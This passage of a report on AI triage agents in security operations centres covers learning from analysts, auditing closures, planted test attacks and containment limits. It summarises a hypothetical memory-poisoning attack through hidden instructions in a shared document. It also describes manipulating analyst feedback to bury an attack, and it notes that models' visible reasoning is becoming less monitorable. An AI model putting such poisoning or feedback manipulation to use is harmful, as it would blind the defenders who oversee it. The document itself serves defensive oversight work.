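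*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found this kind of error propagation in three agents with different tasks. The agents tended to follow the records in their memory, so mistakes in old records led to new mistakes. Adding records selectively and deleting some of them improved performance by an average of 10 percentage points over simpler policies.

### A feedback rule with limits

Microsoft has designed a way to learn from analysts that limits the effect of their feedback. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) describes the algorithm that sorts the queue of incidents, or groups of related alerts, in Microsoft Defender. The algorithm estimates how urgently an analyst should look at each incident, but does not judge whether it is a real attack.

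It breaks an incident into components, such as the detection rule, the severity, the attack technique and any critical server involved. A component's contribution to the score is the product of three numbers:

- how often the component occurs in the incident, with diminishing returns for repetition;
- how rare the component is across all customers' incidents;
- a weight between 0.1 and 2, which Microsoft's security researchers use mainly to play down components that are rare but unimportant.

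The incident's score is the sum of these contributions, so the largest ones accurately explain its rank. The system shows these to analysts as the reasons.

The feedback rule adds a fourth number, a multiplier λ that each customer's SOC has for each component. It starts at 1. An analyst can ask to see a component surfaced more often (y = +1) or less often (y = −1), and the system then updates the multiplier's logarithm:

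log λ ← clip(log λ + y × log(2)/6)

The clip function keeps the result between log 0.5 and log 2, so λ stays between 0.5 and 2. Each signal multiplies or divides λ by the sixth root of 2, which is about 1.12.

| Consecutive signals | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "More often" | 1 | 1.12 | 1.26 | 1.41 | 1.59 | 1.78 | 2 |
| "Less often" | 1 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.5 |

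Suppose an incident scores 60, and a login from an unusual country accounts for 20 of those points. Six "less often" signals reduce the score to 50, and six "more often" signals raise it to 80. Analysts can't teach the algorithm to ignore such logins altogether.

The limits also make old feedback easy to reverse. Once the multiplier reaches 0.5, further "less often" signals have no effect, so even after 100 of them, six signals in the other direction bring the multiplier back to 1.

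The formula counts signals regardless of who sent them, though, so one analyst could halve a component's weight with six clicks. An attacker could prompt those clicks by setting off harmless incidents that share a component with the planned attack. The attack would still appear in the queue, but further down. Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which large organizations received up to 232 incidents a day and never resolved 51% of them, so an incident near the bottom may never get attention.

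Microsoft built and tested this feedback rule but has not switched it on. All the main results come from an algorithm that uses the same weights for every customer. In queues from 1,000 organizations, security experts who had not seen the algorithm's scores chose the incidents that most needed attention. On average, 92.8% of the algorithm's top ten were also in the experts' top ten. This is a better test of the ranking than measuring agreement with analysts who have already seen it, but it does not test learning from analysts' feedback.

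The results support letting experts set the weights. The basic method matched 78.6% of the experts' top ten, and adding the researchers' weights raised this to 90.3%. Customers can see how much each component contributed to a score, but they can't check the choices behind it because Microsoft hasn't published the weights.

The deployed algorithm automatically updates only its measure of how rare each component is. Microsoft recalculates this every day from the last 30 days of incidents and saves the result as a new version. The calculation doesn't use analysts' decisions, so a wrongly closed case can't corrupt it. An attacker could still try to make a component look common by flooding the system with it. Microsoft monitors the components for unusual shifts and can return to an earlier version.

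### Training models on analysts' grades

An older Microsoft system does learn from its customers' decisions. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas, Kalajdjieski and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that recommends a grade for each incident, suggests containment actions and shows similar past incidents. The grades are true positive, false positive and benign positive, which means the incident is only informational.

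Each week, Guided Response trains new models on the grades that customers' analysts have given. If the alerts in one incident have different grades, the incident gets the majority grade, and a tie counts as a true positive. The customer's identity is one of the inputs, so the models can learn each SOC's habits. That helps if a SOC has good reasons for its habits, but the models will also learn to repeat its regular mistakes.

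Microsoft checks that the quality of each new model is within a few percentage points of that of earlier models. It doesn't require an improvement because new detection rules and products keep changing the data. A series of small declines could pass this check unless Microsoft also compared the new model with a much older one.

In the published results, a low error rate hides many missed attacks. The model graded 220 of the test's 1,149 true positives as one of the other two categories, a false-negative rate of 19%. Freitas, Kalajdjieski and colleagues call this error rare because it happened in 2.4% of cases, but that is a share of all 9,160 incidents in the test.

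In the product, Guided Response recommends a grade only above a confidence level at which it is right about 90% of the time. It reaches that level for 41% of incidents, and analysts make the final decision. However, the test used customers' grades as the correct answers, so if an analyst had mistaken an attack for a false alarm, the model was marked correct for making the same mistake.

Freitas, Kalajdjieski and colleagues acknowledge another bias: analysts don't grade every type of incident. They also report that 89% of users' responses to the recommendations were positive, but a positive response meant that the user confirmed the recommendation.

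CrowdStrike, another security company, collects analysts' reasons as well as their decisions. *Inside CrowdStrike's Science-Backed Approach to Building Expert SOC Agents* (CrowdStrike, 2025) describes how the work of the company's Falcon Complete team, which investigates alerts for customers, trains a set of agents called Charlotte AI. In a second post, *Inside the Human-AI Feedback Loop Powering CrowdStrike's Agentic Security*, CrowdStrike says the analysts record which signals mattered, how they interpreted the intent behind the activity and why they took each action. They then use the agents in their daily work and score the agents' decisions, and these reviews become new training data.

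Bad labels are easier to find when analysts record their reasons. If an analyst closed the alert about the Brazilian login "because the employee is traveling", someone can check the employee's calendar, which they wouldn't know to do if the analyst had written only "false positive".

CrowdStrike advertises more than 98% accuracy for triage, defined in a footnote as the share of the agent's decisions that match those of the Falcon Complete team. The same team writes the training data, reviews the agent's work and supplies the benchmark, so the figure can't reveal attacks that the team tends to miss. CrowdStrike also doesn't say whether the analysts made their benchmark decisions before seeing the agent's.

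The company calls the process a "flywheel" in which agents take over simple alerts, analysts then spend more time on difficult ones and produce better training data, and that data improves the agents further. It publishes no accuracy figures for successive rounds of training to support this. Analysts would also review fewer simple alerts, so the agents' mistakes on them could go uncorrected for longer.

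CrowdStrike also suggests that SOCs could make their detection rules more sensitive, because agents can triage the extra noise. The agents would then face many more weak signals, and their accuracy on today's alerts might not hold for those signals.

### Rewriting the agent's instructions

A system can also learn by revising the written instructions its agent follows. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) tested this approach on four types of alerts from a large company's SOC. Chen and Long work at the Chinese technology company Baidu.

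For each type of alert, REFINE starts with 100 past alerts and the analysts' decisions on them. A language model uses all 100 to write a first set of instructions for the agent. The agent then triages small batches of these alerts, prioritizing attacks it has missed, and the model revises the instructions to correct the agent's mistakes. REFINE uses a new version only if it catches every attack among the 100 alerts. If no version does, all alerts of that type go to analysts.

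One run on alerts about stolen credentials shows why this condition is needed. With its first instructions, the agent caught all eight attacks but also escalated 44 of the 92 harmless alerts, so only 56% of its verdicts were right. The model then added a rule about trusted software, which raised accuracy to 86% but made the agent miss two attacks. After more revisions, the agent caught all eight again, with 91% accuracy.

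Two other revisions got every alert in their batch of five right, but only 21% and 22% of the full set. Any SOC that lets an agent draw general lessons from a handful of corrections could have the same problem.

Chen and colleagues then tested the instructions on 150 later alerts of each type. The agent missed no attacks in three of the four types. The results for the fourth type, suspicious programs running on a computer, show that learning can make an agent more dangerous.

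| Alerts about suspicious programs | Accuracy | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with no learned instructions | 72% | 23% |
| GEPA, which revises instructions | 73% | 51% |
| ACE, which accumulates rules | 75% | 42% |
| REFINE | 78% | 19% |

GEPA and ACE are general methods that don't require the agent to catch every attack. Both made the agent slightly more accurate but roughly doubled the share of attacks it missed. A SOC that looked only at accuracy would have approved both changes.

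On the later credential alerts, REFINE's accuracy fell to 54%, mostly because the company had installed programs that were not in the earlier data. The agent escalated many harmless alerts about these programs but still caught every attack. Needless escalations are a better kind of error for a triage agent than missed attacks, because analysts notice them.

The condition is weaker than it sounds, because the set contained only eight credential attacks. An agent that misses 30% of attacks would catch all eight about once in 17 tries, and REFINE tries many versions, so one could pass by chance. In these data, an "attack" is an alert that an analyst escalated, so if analysts had wrongly closed a real attack, REFINE would treat it as harmless and might teach the agent to close similar alerts. Chen and colleagues also assume that nobody has manipulated the alerts or the labels.

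### Inspecting and undoing what the system has learned

The table compares these systems by how easily a SOC can find and reverse a bad change.

| What changes | Examples | Inspecting a change | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored cases | Elastic's past cases | Anyone can read a case, but its influence on a verdict is hard to isolate | Correct or remove the case, then check later cases that relied on it |
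| Instructions | REFINE, Microsoft's lessons | Readable, but testing is needed to see the effect | Restore the earlier text or reject the lesson |
| Thresholds and ranking weights | Guided Response's confidence threshold, Microsoft's ranking multipliers | One number, whose effect on past cases is easy to calculate | Reset the number |
| Model weights | Guided Response, CrowdStrike | Unreadable, so developers must compare the model's behavior on test cases | Return to an earlier model or retrain |

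Numbers such as the ranking multipliers are the easiest to control. Before accepting a change, a SOC could recalculate last month's queue and see which incidents would have moved down. But a multiplier can express very little. For example, it can't record that logins from Brazil are normal for one employee who uses a particular VPN.

Stored cases can record that, but they are harder to undo because later decisions may have relied on them. Elastic's instructions help by requiring the Pattern Finder to link to any earlier case it finds with exactly the same activity. If an analyst later discovers that the earlier case was an attack, they can search for that link to find the cases that may have repeated the mistake.

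Administrators can properly inspect written instructions only if they are short enough to read in full. REFINE's final instructions had between about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, while ACE's accumulated rules had between 18,000 and 58,000. An administrator could review REFINE's instructions after every change, but few would review rules as long as ACE's that often.

Correcting a bad label doesn't change a model that has already been trained on it. Guided Response trains new models every week, so a corrected label can influence the next model. Returning to an earlier model is faster but discards everything useful the system has learned since.

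### Who may write to memory

A SOC can prevent some of these problems by controlling what enters the agent's memory. By default, Microsoft's triage agent only records an analyst's correction for later audits. To teach the agent, the analyst has to select a separate option. The analyst can then preview the lesson the agent has drawn, and the system checks whether it conflicts with earlier feedback. So far, the agent can learn only from emails.

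Lessons are easier to add than to remove. Any analyst with at least the same permissions as the agent can teach it, but only a security administrator can reject a lesson. If an early lesson is wrong, the conflict check can also block a later, correct lesson until an administrator rejects the wrong one. It would be safer to let any analyst suspend a lesson. It would also be safer to require a second person's approval for lessons that lead the agent to close more alerts, because mistakes in those lessons are the hardest to notice.

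Attackers may also find ways to write to an agent's memory. *Guarding AI memory* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a hypothetical attack on an office assistant. The assistant reads hidden instructions in a shared document but does not act on them. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, and the assistant saves the attacker's text to its memory. By then, the user has no reason to connect the change with the document.

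A triage agent is especially exposed to this because attackers write many of the emails, file names and commands it reads. Microsoft recommends using ordinary software to control access to memory, because instructions to a model are not a reliable security barrier. In a SOC, the agent that reads alerts could be allowed to propose lessons but not save them.

### Records of origin and expiry dates

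Microsoft's feedback page lists who taught each lesson, when, and on which alert, together with the analyst's original words. This lets an administrator trace a strange verdict to its source. For every stored case, a SOC should also record whether a person or an agent closed it, and whether the analyst saw the agent's verdict before deciding. The SOC could then give less weight to labels that may only repeat the agent's verdict.

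These records need to outlast the agent. Removing Microsoft's triage agent also deletes its lessons, so a SOC that removes it in a hurry could lose the list it needs to find the affected alerts.

Memories also go out of date. Chen and colleagues give the example of an indicator, such as a network address, that once called for escalation, but alerts about it become harmless after the company blocks it at the edge of the network. REFINE therefore learns from a fresh sample of recent alerts each time instead of adding to old ones. The opposite change is more dangerous, for example if an attacker starts to use a VPN address that analysts have approved. Microsoft recommends checking a memory for relevance, freshness and tampering each time the agent retrieves it.

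How long a memory should be kept depends on how often the activity it records occurs. Elastic's agents look back 30 days, while Guided Response searches the past 180 days for similar incidents. Neither period would cover an annual penetration test, so a SOC might need to keep a few such cases longer and have someone renew them.

An expiry date doesn't remove a mistake that the agents keep repeating. Suppose an attacker logs in from Brazil every three weeks. Each time, the agents call the login benign because of the previous case, and an analyst accepts the verdict with one click. There will always be a precedent less than 30 days old, even if nobody has examined the logins since the first one. To prevent this, a closure that relies on an earlier case could keep that case's expiry date, so that an analyst eventually has to investigate the login from scratch.

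## How audits and tests reveal an agent's errors

A wrong closure usually stays hidden until someone reviews it, so a SOC has to estimate how many attacks its agent is missing. The SOC can base the estimate on a review of sampled closures or on test attacks it plants itself.

### Blind audits of closed alerts

Suppose the agent closed 10,000 alerts last month. Analysts pick 300 of them at random, investigate them from scratch with the agent's verdict hidden, and find no attack. If a share p of all closures were wrong, the chance of such a clean result would be

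(1 − p)^300,

which drops to 5% when p is about 1%. The SOC can then say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the closures were wrong. That still allows 100 missed attacks. For any clean sample of n cases, the limit is roughly 3/n.

To turn this into a false-negative rate, the SOC also needs the number of attacks the agent caught. If analysts confirmed 160 attacks among the month's escalations, 100 missed attacks would mean a false-negative rate of 38%. If the agent missed 40 attacks, or one in five, the audit would still find none of them 30% of the time.

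A clean audit gives almost no evidence about missed attacks when attacks are very rare. If only 0.01% of alerts come from attacks, a script that closed every alert would pass an audit of 300 cases 97% of the time. Showing that fewer than one closure in 10,000 is wrong would take about 30,000 clean reviews. The same 300 reviews can still reveal common faults. If the agent skipped a required check in 5% of its closures, reviewers would find about 15 of them.

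Reviewers' mistakes weaken the result further. If reviewers missed attacks as often as the analysts in Bono's phishing trial did, the limit of 100 missed attacks would rise to about 120 if they couldn't see the agent's verdict and to about 185 if they could.

False alarms are the bigger nuisance. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the social media company Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to forbidden content. If reviewers recognize a share r of real violations and wrongly flag a share f of harmless items, the measured rate is

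r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate).

If the true violation rate is 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the reported violations false. Reviewers with the same false-alarm rate as Bono's analysts who worked without a verdict would flag about 105 of the 300 audited closures, so a second analyst has to confirm each supposed attack before the SOC counts it.

A SOC can measure r by slipping known attacks into the audit queue. Similarly, Pinterest checks the language model that labels its daily samples against a "gold set" of items that its policy specialists have labeled.

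### Auditing riskier closures more often

An audit finds more attacks if it concentrates on the closures most likely to be wrong. In the example below, the agent missed 40 attacks, and 36 of them are in a group of 1,000 closures that the SOC considers risky.

| | Risky closures | Other closures |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Missed attacks, unknown to the SOC | 36 | 4 |
| Audited | 150 | 150 |
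| Closures that each audited case represents | 6.7 | 60 |
| Attacks found, on average | 5.4 | 0.07 |

A plain random sample of 300 would find 1.2 attacks on average. This one finds between five and six, but the SOC must reweight the results because each risky case in the sample represents about 6.7 risky cases. If the sample contains five attacks among the risky cases and none among the others, the estimate is 5 × 6.7, or about 33 missed attacks. Without reweighting, the SOC would estimate 167 from 5 in 300. The estimate's standard deviation is 21 missed attacks, compared with 36 for the plain random sample, which would need about 840 cases to be as precise.

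However, the SOC now knows less about the other 9,000 closures. Even if a sample of 150 of them contains no missed attacks, the full group could still contain up to about 180. The design therefore gives a better estimate if the SOC is right about where the risk lies, but a weaker guarantee if it is wrong.

Pinterest has used this kind of sampling every day for over a year. Its system selects items with probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score plus a small constant. The constant gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection. If a SOC never audited the closures its agent was most confident in, reweighting the audit results could not account for any attacks among them.

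*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines risk scores with fixed groups, so that every group contributes cases in proportion to its size. In a test on images of handwritten digits, where the model misread 1% of the images, 100 labels chosen this way gave about the same precision as 900 chosen at random. The gain was much smaller on credit defaults, a factor of 1.42, and in some tests risk scores alone did better than the combination. None of the five public datasets contained security alerts.

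Empty searches are a reasonable first sign of risk. In ALERT-BENCH, only ten of the 225 attack investigations by AIDA, the agent with separate roles for proposing and judging a verdict, included an empty search. Tsegai and colleagues report that AIDA closed four of those ten, and those four were among its seven missed attacks. But AIDA averaged more than one empty search per investigation across all alerts, so a SOC that flagged every closure that followed an empty search as risky would flag many harmless ones.

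### How SOCs sample their work

SOCs audited samples of human analysts' work before they had agents. Peters and Hencinski (2021) describe daily checks at Expel, a company that monitors customers' systems. A program draws 20 of the day's 500 or so alerts at random, and an inspector goes through a checklist for each. The day's work passes if the inspector finds no more than four defects. The method follows ISO 2859-1, a standard for inspecting batches of manufactured goods.

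Such a check detects sloppy work in general but is far too coarse to detect missed attacks. If analysts handled one alert in ten badly, a day's work would still pass the check 96% of the time.

The security company InfoGuard applies the same standard to analyses written by AI. *AI Analyses in the SOC* (Bortoluzzi, 2026) explains that the company's software randomly selects cases each week, with critical cases more likely to be chosen. Reviewers sort errors into three classes. Class A includes overlooked serious incidents and broken escalation rules, and the company tolerates very few of these errors. Unclear justifications are class B, and procedural slips are class C. A case with several errors is classified by the most serious one, so formal defects can't hide a dangerous error.

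InfoGuard's approach relaxes inspection after a run of good batches and can eventually accept some batches without a detailed check. This works for manufactured parts such as screws, because a machine that makes good ones today will probably make good ones tomorrow. But attackers adapt, so a security operations center (SOC) should never stop random review entirely.

Neither Bortoluzzi nor Peters and Hencinski mention hiding the original verdict from reviewers. The experiments on phishing and radiology support hiding it, and work in statistics and content moderation supports reweighting.

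Other companies state their samples as percentages. *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* (Tevet, 2025) says the company's analysts evaluate a random 5% of all alerts. A customer can't judge from a percentage alone how much an audit can show, because that depends on the number of cases checked. If analysts check 5% of 1,000 closures and find no errors, they have reviewed 50 cases, and the upper limit on the error rate is 6%. For 100,000 closures, the same percentage is 5,000 cases, and the limit falls to 0.06%.

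According to PwC, SOCs usually sample about 10% of closed tickets, and the firm now offers an AI agent that reviews all of them. Reviewing every ticket removes the sampling error but leaves the reviewing agent's errors. If it searches the same logs in the same way as the agent that closed the tickets, it may well make the same mistakes. A SOC would still need people to audit a random sample of the tickets both agents passed.

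### Planting attacks

A SOC that plants an attack knows what its analysts should find and doesn't have to wait for a real attack, which is rare. *SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that assembles recorded attack traffic into a new attack, fits it to the local network and replays it at a random time. The analysts don't know what is coming or when. The tool then compares their report with the attack it injected.

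In the test, 124 students acted as analysts on a university's real SOC equipment. They faced two attacks, each using either a good or a bad configuration of the SOC. The method detected the difference in accuracy between the configurations and reported no differences where none should have existed. The test involved no AI agent, but a SOC could score an agent's verdicts the same way.

If an agent escalates all 60 planted attacks, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate is still about 5%. This limit applies only to attacks like the planted ones. If the 60 were ten slight variations on each of six attacks, and the agent treats all variations of an attack alike, the SOC has only six independent results, and the limit rises to 39%.

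A perfect test score may be weak evidence that an agent is reliable. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) gives an example from a simulation of a large company's systems, modeled on Google's published designs, with 26 types of attack. In the complete setup, fixed rules sent 80% of the detected attacks straight to analysts, and Google's Gemini 4 judged the alerts from the other 25 attacks. Gemini dismissed none of them, but with so few attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as 11%. In three fresh simulations, the same setup missed four attacks because Gemini closed their alerts.

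The system as a whole detected 57% of the attacks in the fresh simulations, but only 17% of those whose types Canale had kept out of the tuning. A SOC that tests the system by planting the attacks its engineers used to tune it will therefore overestimate how well it detects new types of attack.

The planted attack also has to reach the agent. Google's security platform can inject simulated attack events, but Google Cloud's *Use event simulation for detection coverage evaluation* explains that the platform labels them and keeps the resulting detections out of triage, cases and playbooks. By default, the simulation tests the detection rules but not what happens to an alert afterwards. To test a triage agent, a SOC needs to keep the label where the agent can't read it. A few people should know about the test so that they can stop a needless containment.

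They also have to keep the result out of the learning loop. If an analyst closes a planted attack as "harmless, just a test", the agent may later cite that decision as a reason to close a real attack.

Realistic test material is hard to produce. Cisco Talos notes that hiring a red team, a group that carries out mock attacks, takes weeks and produces only the scenario the team ran. Language models can now write artificial attack logs much faster, though Microsoft says these don't replace all testing in a lab. Artificial logs may also contain patterns that reveal which events are attacks. Canale checked for this by measuring how well irrelevant features separated attack events from normal ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Identifiers scored 0.50, but the format of the events scored 0.61 and their timing 0.63. A SOC could run the same check on its planted attacks before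 trusting an agent's score on them.

### Testing a change to the agent

A new model, a revised instruction or a batch of lessons can each change which attacks the agent misses. The first test is to run the old and new versions of the agent on the same fixed set of past cases, which have carefully checked answers.

The agent must not learn from this test set. In a system like Elastic's, the agent could look up the answer to a test case left among the stored cases. Each test case also needs a saved copy of the surrounding logs, because a search will find nothing once the SOC has deleted the originals. Ndichu and colleagues recommend splitting data by date, so that a system learns from earlier alerts and is tested on later ones.

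The test set should include types of attack that were absent from training. Canale started with a small triage model that wrongly closed 36% of attack alerts of unfamiliar types. After further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, it closed between 43% and 86% of them in six separate runs. When a second round of training on labeled examples replaced the reinforcement learning, the rate fell to 13%. A team therefore can't assume that more training makes an agent safer, even when the training rewards correct verdicts.

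One run per version isn't enough either. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an agent ten times on the same 794 cases, and the agent's scores had standard deviations of one to three percentage points. With a standard deviation of two points, single runs of two identical versions could easily differ by five points. Averaging ten runs of each version reduces the difference due to chance to less than two points.

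An automatic test may not run the agent at all. The open-source project AiSOC requires every code change to pass an automatic test, but according to its documentation, the test uses fixed code and artificial data and never runs the language-model agent. The test can catch a broken component, but a change that made the agent close more alerts about real attacks would pass.

If the new version does well on the fixed set, the SOC can run it alongside the old one. Both investigate the same live alerts, but only the old version's verdicts take effect. The new version needs its own copy of the memory so that neither version learns from the other.

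Analysts then need to review only the alerts on which the two disagree. Suppose the versions agree on 19,600 of 20,000 alerts, and blind review of the other 400 gives this result:

| | Alerts | Real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Old version escalated, new version closed | 300 | 12 |
| Old version closed, new version escalated | 100 | 3 |

The new version sends analysts 200 fewer escalations than the old one but misses nine more attacks. If the two versions were equally good at catching attacks, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur by chance only about 3.5% of the time. The SOC can find this difference without knowing the total number of attacks, because an attack that both versions closed adds one to each version's count of misses. The comparison therefore can't show how many attacks both versions missed, so the blind audits have to continue.

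The argument for this pairing is statistical. Canale used the same idea in simulation by adding one change at a time to an otherwise identical stream of events.

When the new version takes over, it can start with a small random share of alerts, or with one type of alert whose mistakes would do little harm. The SOC should write down beforehand what will send it back to the old version. It might choose these conditions:

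- The new version closes a planted attack that the old one escalated.
- Auditors confirm more than a set number of missed attacks.
- The investigation load falls by more than a quarter and nobody can explain why.
- The share of failed searches doubles.

A team that has spent weeks on an upgrade will find reasons to excuse a bad result if it hasn't agreed on a limit in advance. Pinterest sets such limits for its measurements, and its system alerts the person on duty when a weekly change exceeds one.

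### Noticing drift

An agent's performance can also drift when nobody has changed the agent, because the company, the attackers and the logs change. CrowdStrike says its analysts continuously score its agents' decisions, partly to detect this drift.

Audits of ordinary size are slow to reveal a rise in an agent's error rate. If the share of closures that were wrong doubled from 0.4% to 0.8%, a SOC would need roughly 5,800 reviews from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A SOC that audits 300 closures a week would take more than four months to collect the second batch. It therefore also has to track daily counts, such as escalations, searches that return nothing, and disagreements between the agent and analysts, and investigate when one changes suddenly.

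Suppose an agent that normally escalates 500 of 10,000 daily alerts escalates only 300 today. Random variation alone would rarely move the number by more than about 45, though real alerts come in bursts and vary more. Dropzone AI uses rolling averages to follow long-term trends in its agent's accuracy, but a long average is too slow to reveal a sudden fall. If escalations stayed at 300 a day, their 30-day average would drop by only 1.3% on the first day and by 9% after a week.

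Managers may welcome the fall because it looks like progress. It can have several causes:

| Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|
| Fewer attacks or less noise | Whether the detection rules also raised fewer alerts |
| A log source has stopped working | Whether more searches are failing or coming back empty |
| A new lesson or a bad precedent | Whether many closures rely on the same memory entry |
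| A changed model or new instructions | Whether the agent now gives different verdicts on the fixed test set |
| Attackers imitating harmless activity | A fresh blind audit of the alert types with fewer escalations |

Rerunning the fixed test set is especially useful because its evidence never changes. If the verdicts differ by more than they normally do between runs, something about the agent has changed, perhaps because a vendor updated the model. Otherwise, the cause is more likely to be in the incoming alerts or the logs. After an alarm, Pinterest similarly relabels the same sample and sends the most influential cases to specialists before it accepts that the change is real.

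### What to record for each decision

All of these checks depend on what the SOC saved at the time. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a research design for a security agent, includes a ledger that nobody can alter afterwards, as AIDA does. It records the state of the network, the chosen action, the version of the agent's policy and the evidence cited, and a separate log holds the agent's confidence. A triage agent that learns needs a somewhat longer record:

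| Item | What the SOC can do with it |
|---|---|
| Evidence retrieved, with the exact log entries | Check the verdict, or rerun the case after the logs have expired |
| Every search, including failed and empty ones | Find closures with weak support |
| Versions of the model, instructions, tools and detection rule | Link a change in behavior to an update |
| Memory entries used | Find every verdict that relied on a bad precedent |
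| Verdict, confidence and action | Compare confidence with later findings |
| Human decision, and whether the person had seen the verdict | Separate independent judgments from possible agreement out of habit |
| Chance of selection for audit | Reweight the results correctly |
| Later outcome | Correct the verdict and measure missed attacks |

Logs need to record failed searches separately from empty ones, because an empty result may mean that the activity never happened, while a failed search gives no evidence either way.

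The agent's written reasoning can go into the record too, but it can't replace the log of searches. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) finds that a model's visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how it reaches its answers. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports a similar trend and links it partly to better base models, which can solve more without writing out their steps. An auditor can use the reasoning to decide where to look, then check each statement against the evidence.

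The later outcome is the item a SOC is most likely to leave blank, since it may arrive months after the case was closed. When an outside party reports an intrusion, someone should search for every alert the agent closed on the affected accounts and computers and enter the outcome in each record. The SOC can then add those cases to the fixed test set, because they are real attacks the agent missed, and planted attacks or engineers' guesses can't be relied on to reproduce them.

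## Automated containment and faulty updates

In triage, escalating a doubtful alert is usually the safe choice. Escalating is riskier in containment, because an attacker can keep working while the agent waits for someone to approve isolating a computer. But if the agent acts at once, it may shut down a system that was never under attack.

### Weighing delay against a wrongful isolation

In an invented case, an agent estimates a 70% chance that an attacker controls a computer. An analyst needs 20 minutes to approve isolating it, and a real attacker would do $5,000 of damage a minute. The expected cost of waiting is 0.7 × 20 × $5,000, or $70,000. The expected cost of isolating the computer without waiting is the 30% chance of a false alarm multiplied by the harm from a needless isolation, which depends on the computer.

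| | Employee's laptop | Payment server |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from a wrongful isolation | $500 | $300,000 |
| Expected cost of acting now | $150 | $90,000 |
| Expected cost of waiting | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Decision | Isolate | Ask |
| Chance of attack that would justify acting | 0.5% | 75% |

In general, the agent should act without approval when

p × D × t > (1 − p) × W,

where p is the chance of an attack, D the damage per minute, t the delay in minutes and W the harm from a wrongful isolation. Solving for p gives W / (W + D × t), which produces the last row of the table. It has the same form as the cost threshold for closing alerts.

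Almost no change in these numbers would alter the decision about the laptop, but the agent should isolate the server too if approval took 26 minutes or the attacker did $6,500 of damage a minute. A SOC might reasonably have one rule for office hours and another for 3 a.m., when it can take an hour to reach anyone.

The calculation also assumes that the analyst corrects the agent's mistakes. If the analyst approves whatever the agent proposes, the company pays for the delay without preventing any wrongful isolations. Asking about the server would then cost $160,000 on average, compared with $90,000 for acting at once.

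Canale compared the two approaches in a simulation with 73 attacks. When a person reviewed every alert, the SOC contained 32 attacks, in a median time of 28.7 minutes. Under the automatic policy, the system isolated whatever the model classified as malicious with at least 80% confidence, closed what it classified as benign and left the rest to a person. It contained only 17 attacks, but the median time fell to 8.9 minutes and human reviews fell from 76 to 6 a day.

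Of the 16 automatic actions a day, two affected harmless activity, such as an engineer working on an incident. With a 95% confidence requirement, the system still took 14 actions a day, and 1.3 of them were wrong.

The automatic policy also let the model close alerts, which can leave attacks uncontained. The drop from 32 attacks to 17 is therefore not an argument against fast containment, since isolating one computer early can't have that effect on other attacks. A SOC could let the agent isolate computers but still send its benign verdicts to people, though Canale did not test this combination. The medians cover different sets of attacks, so they don't show that automation would have saved 20 minutes on any particular attack.

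### Limits by reversibility, reach and speed

Nobody can estimate the damage from every possible outage while an attack is under way, so a SOC needs to set limits beforehand. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes that an accountable person define an "action envelope", the set of actions a machine may take without asking. Any action outside the envelope requires approval, even when there is no time to wait for it.

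Ghanem treats reversibility as the most important criterion. An agent may block a network address by itself if the block expires automatically. It may isolate a production computer by itself only if the SOC has tested an automatic way to restore it. The other criteria are the severity of an error, the time available, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker can influence the evidence. The last one matters because an attacker who can make a payment server look compromised could get the agent to shut it down.

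The table applies this reasoning to some common actions.

| Action | If it is wrong | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine one email | A message arrives late | Agent |
| Isolate one laptop | One employee stops work until an analyst releases it | Agent, up to a fixed number of laptops |
| Isolate a payment server | Customers can't pay, and some don't come back | Analyst, unless tested restoration keeps the outage short |
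| Revoke all employees' credentials | The whole company is locked out | Two people |
| Wipe a disk | Data without a backup are lost | A person, every time |

An action can be easy to undo and still do lasting harm. An analyst can reconnect the payment server in a minute, but that doesn't bring back the failed payments.

The research design *SENTINEL-RL* lets its agent act on its own only when the action is reversible. The agent must attach a reversal script to each action it proposes, so that an analyst can undo it with one click. It first tries the action on a simulated copy of the network to avoid mistakes such as isolating the only working DNS server, which other computers need to find each other by name. The simulation can reveal such a mistake only if it includes the dependencies involved.

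What the agent may do should also depend on timing. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) borrows an idea from the regulation of self-driving cars, which may drive themselves only in specified conditions. It defines an agent's permitted conditions by asset, time, data sensitivity and type of response. In its example, the agent may isolate a test machine by itself but needs two approvals for production accounts. If the agent's information about planned changes is missing or out of date, it may only give advice.

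A hypothetical case in the same paper shows why agents need to account for planned changes. An agent sees a server rename thousands of files, takes this for ransomware and isolates the server, but the company had approved the renaming as part of a migration. If companies strictly banned containment during maintenance, attackers would know when to strike, so Kang and colleagues allow exceptions for strong signs of ransomware. They tested the framework only by reasoning through two such scenarios.

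### Expiry times, caps and unanswered requests

A time limit reduces the harm from a mistaken isolation. Suppose the $300,000 for the payment server is the cost of a five-hour outage at $1,000 a minute. If the isolation expires after 30 minutes, a mistake costs at most $30,000, and the expected cost of acting falls from $90,000 to $9,000. The agent should then isolate the server at once and ask for approval to keep it isolated.

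A time limit on isolation works only if the server resumes normal service quickly after its release. The limit also has to be longer than an analyst needs to respond, or the agent may reconnect a real attacker before anyone has looked. The SOC should page a second person before the isolation expires.

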